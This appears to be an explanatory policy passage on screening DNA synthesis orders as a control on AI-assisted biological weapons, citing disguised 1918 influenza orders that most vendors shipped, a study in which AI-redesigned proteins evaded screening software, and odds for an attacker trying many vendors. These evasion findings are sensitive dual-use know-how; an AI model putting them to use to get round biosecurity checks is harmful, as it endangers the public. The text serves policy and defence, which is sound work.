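Biological weapons require a physical step that can be controlled after the model has given its answer. Someone who wants to build a virus from instructions needs its genetic material, and most laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A careful company first checks who the customer is. Software then compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins. If it finds a match, a biologist examines the order and asks what it is for. A vaccine laboratory can show permits that a stranger with a home address probably doesn't have. The company then ships the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities.

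This check works the same way whether the customer used a closed model, an open one or a textbook. The regulator also needs little AI expertise, because an inspector with a biologist's help can place disguised orders and see which companies fill them.

In 2024, with the FBI's approval, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. The result shows how weak the existing checks were, though assembling a working virus from the fragments would have taken considerable skill.

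AI can also help to disguise an order. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used AI tools to redesign 72 dangerous proteins with different sequences that might still work. The screening software missed many of the new versions. After an update by its developers, it caught an average of 97% of those most likely to work. The team didn't make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

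Even a good check can fail if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose every company catches 95% of dangerous orders. An attacker who tries ten companies has about a 40% chance that at least one will ship, if the companies' mistakes are independent. If the first company to refuse alerts the others and the police, and they act in time, the chance falls to about 5%. Sharing refusals helps more here than raising each company's catch rate from 95% to 99%, which would lower the chance to nearly 10%.

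A single company that doesn't screen can make the screening of DNA orders ineffective, so the rule has to cover every seller. A 2024 American framework required only buyers with federal research money to use companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. A complete rule would also have to cover the benchtop machines that let a laboratory make DNA itself, for example by requiring the machines to check each sequence before printing it. No check on DNA orders would prevent people from collecting some pathogens and toxins from nature.

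Hacking has no equivalent step, because an attacker needs only a computer and a network connection. The case for controlling a model's release is therefore stronger for hacking than for pathogens, provided that utilities and software companies get the model early enough to fix the vulnerabilities it finds.
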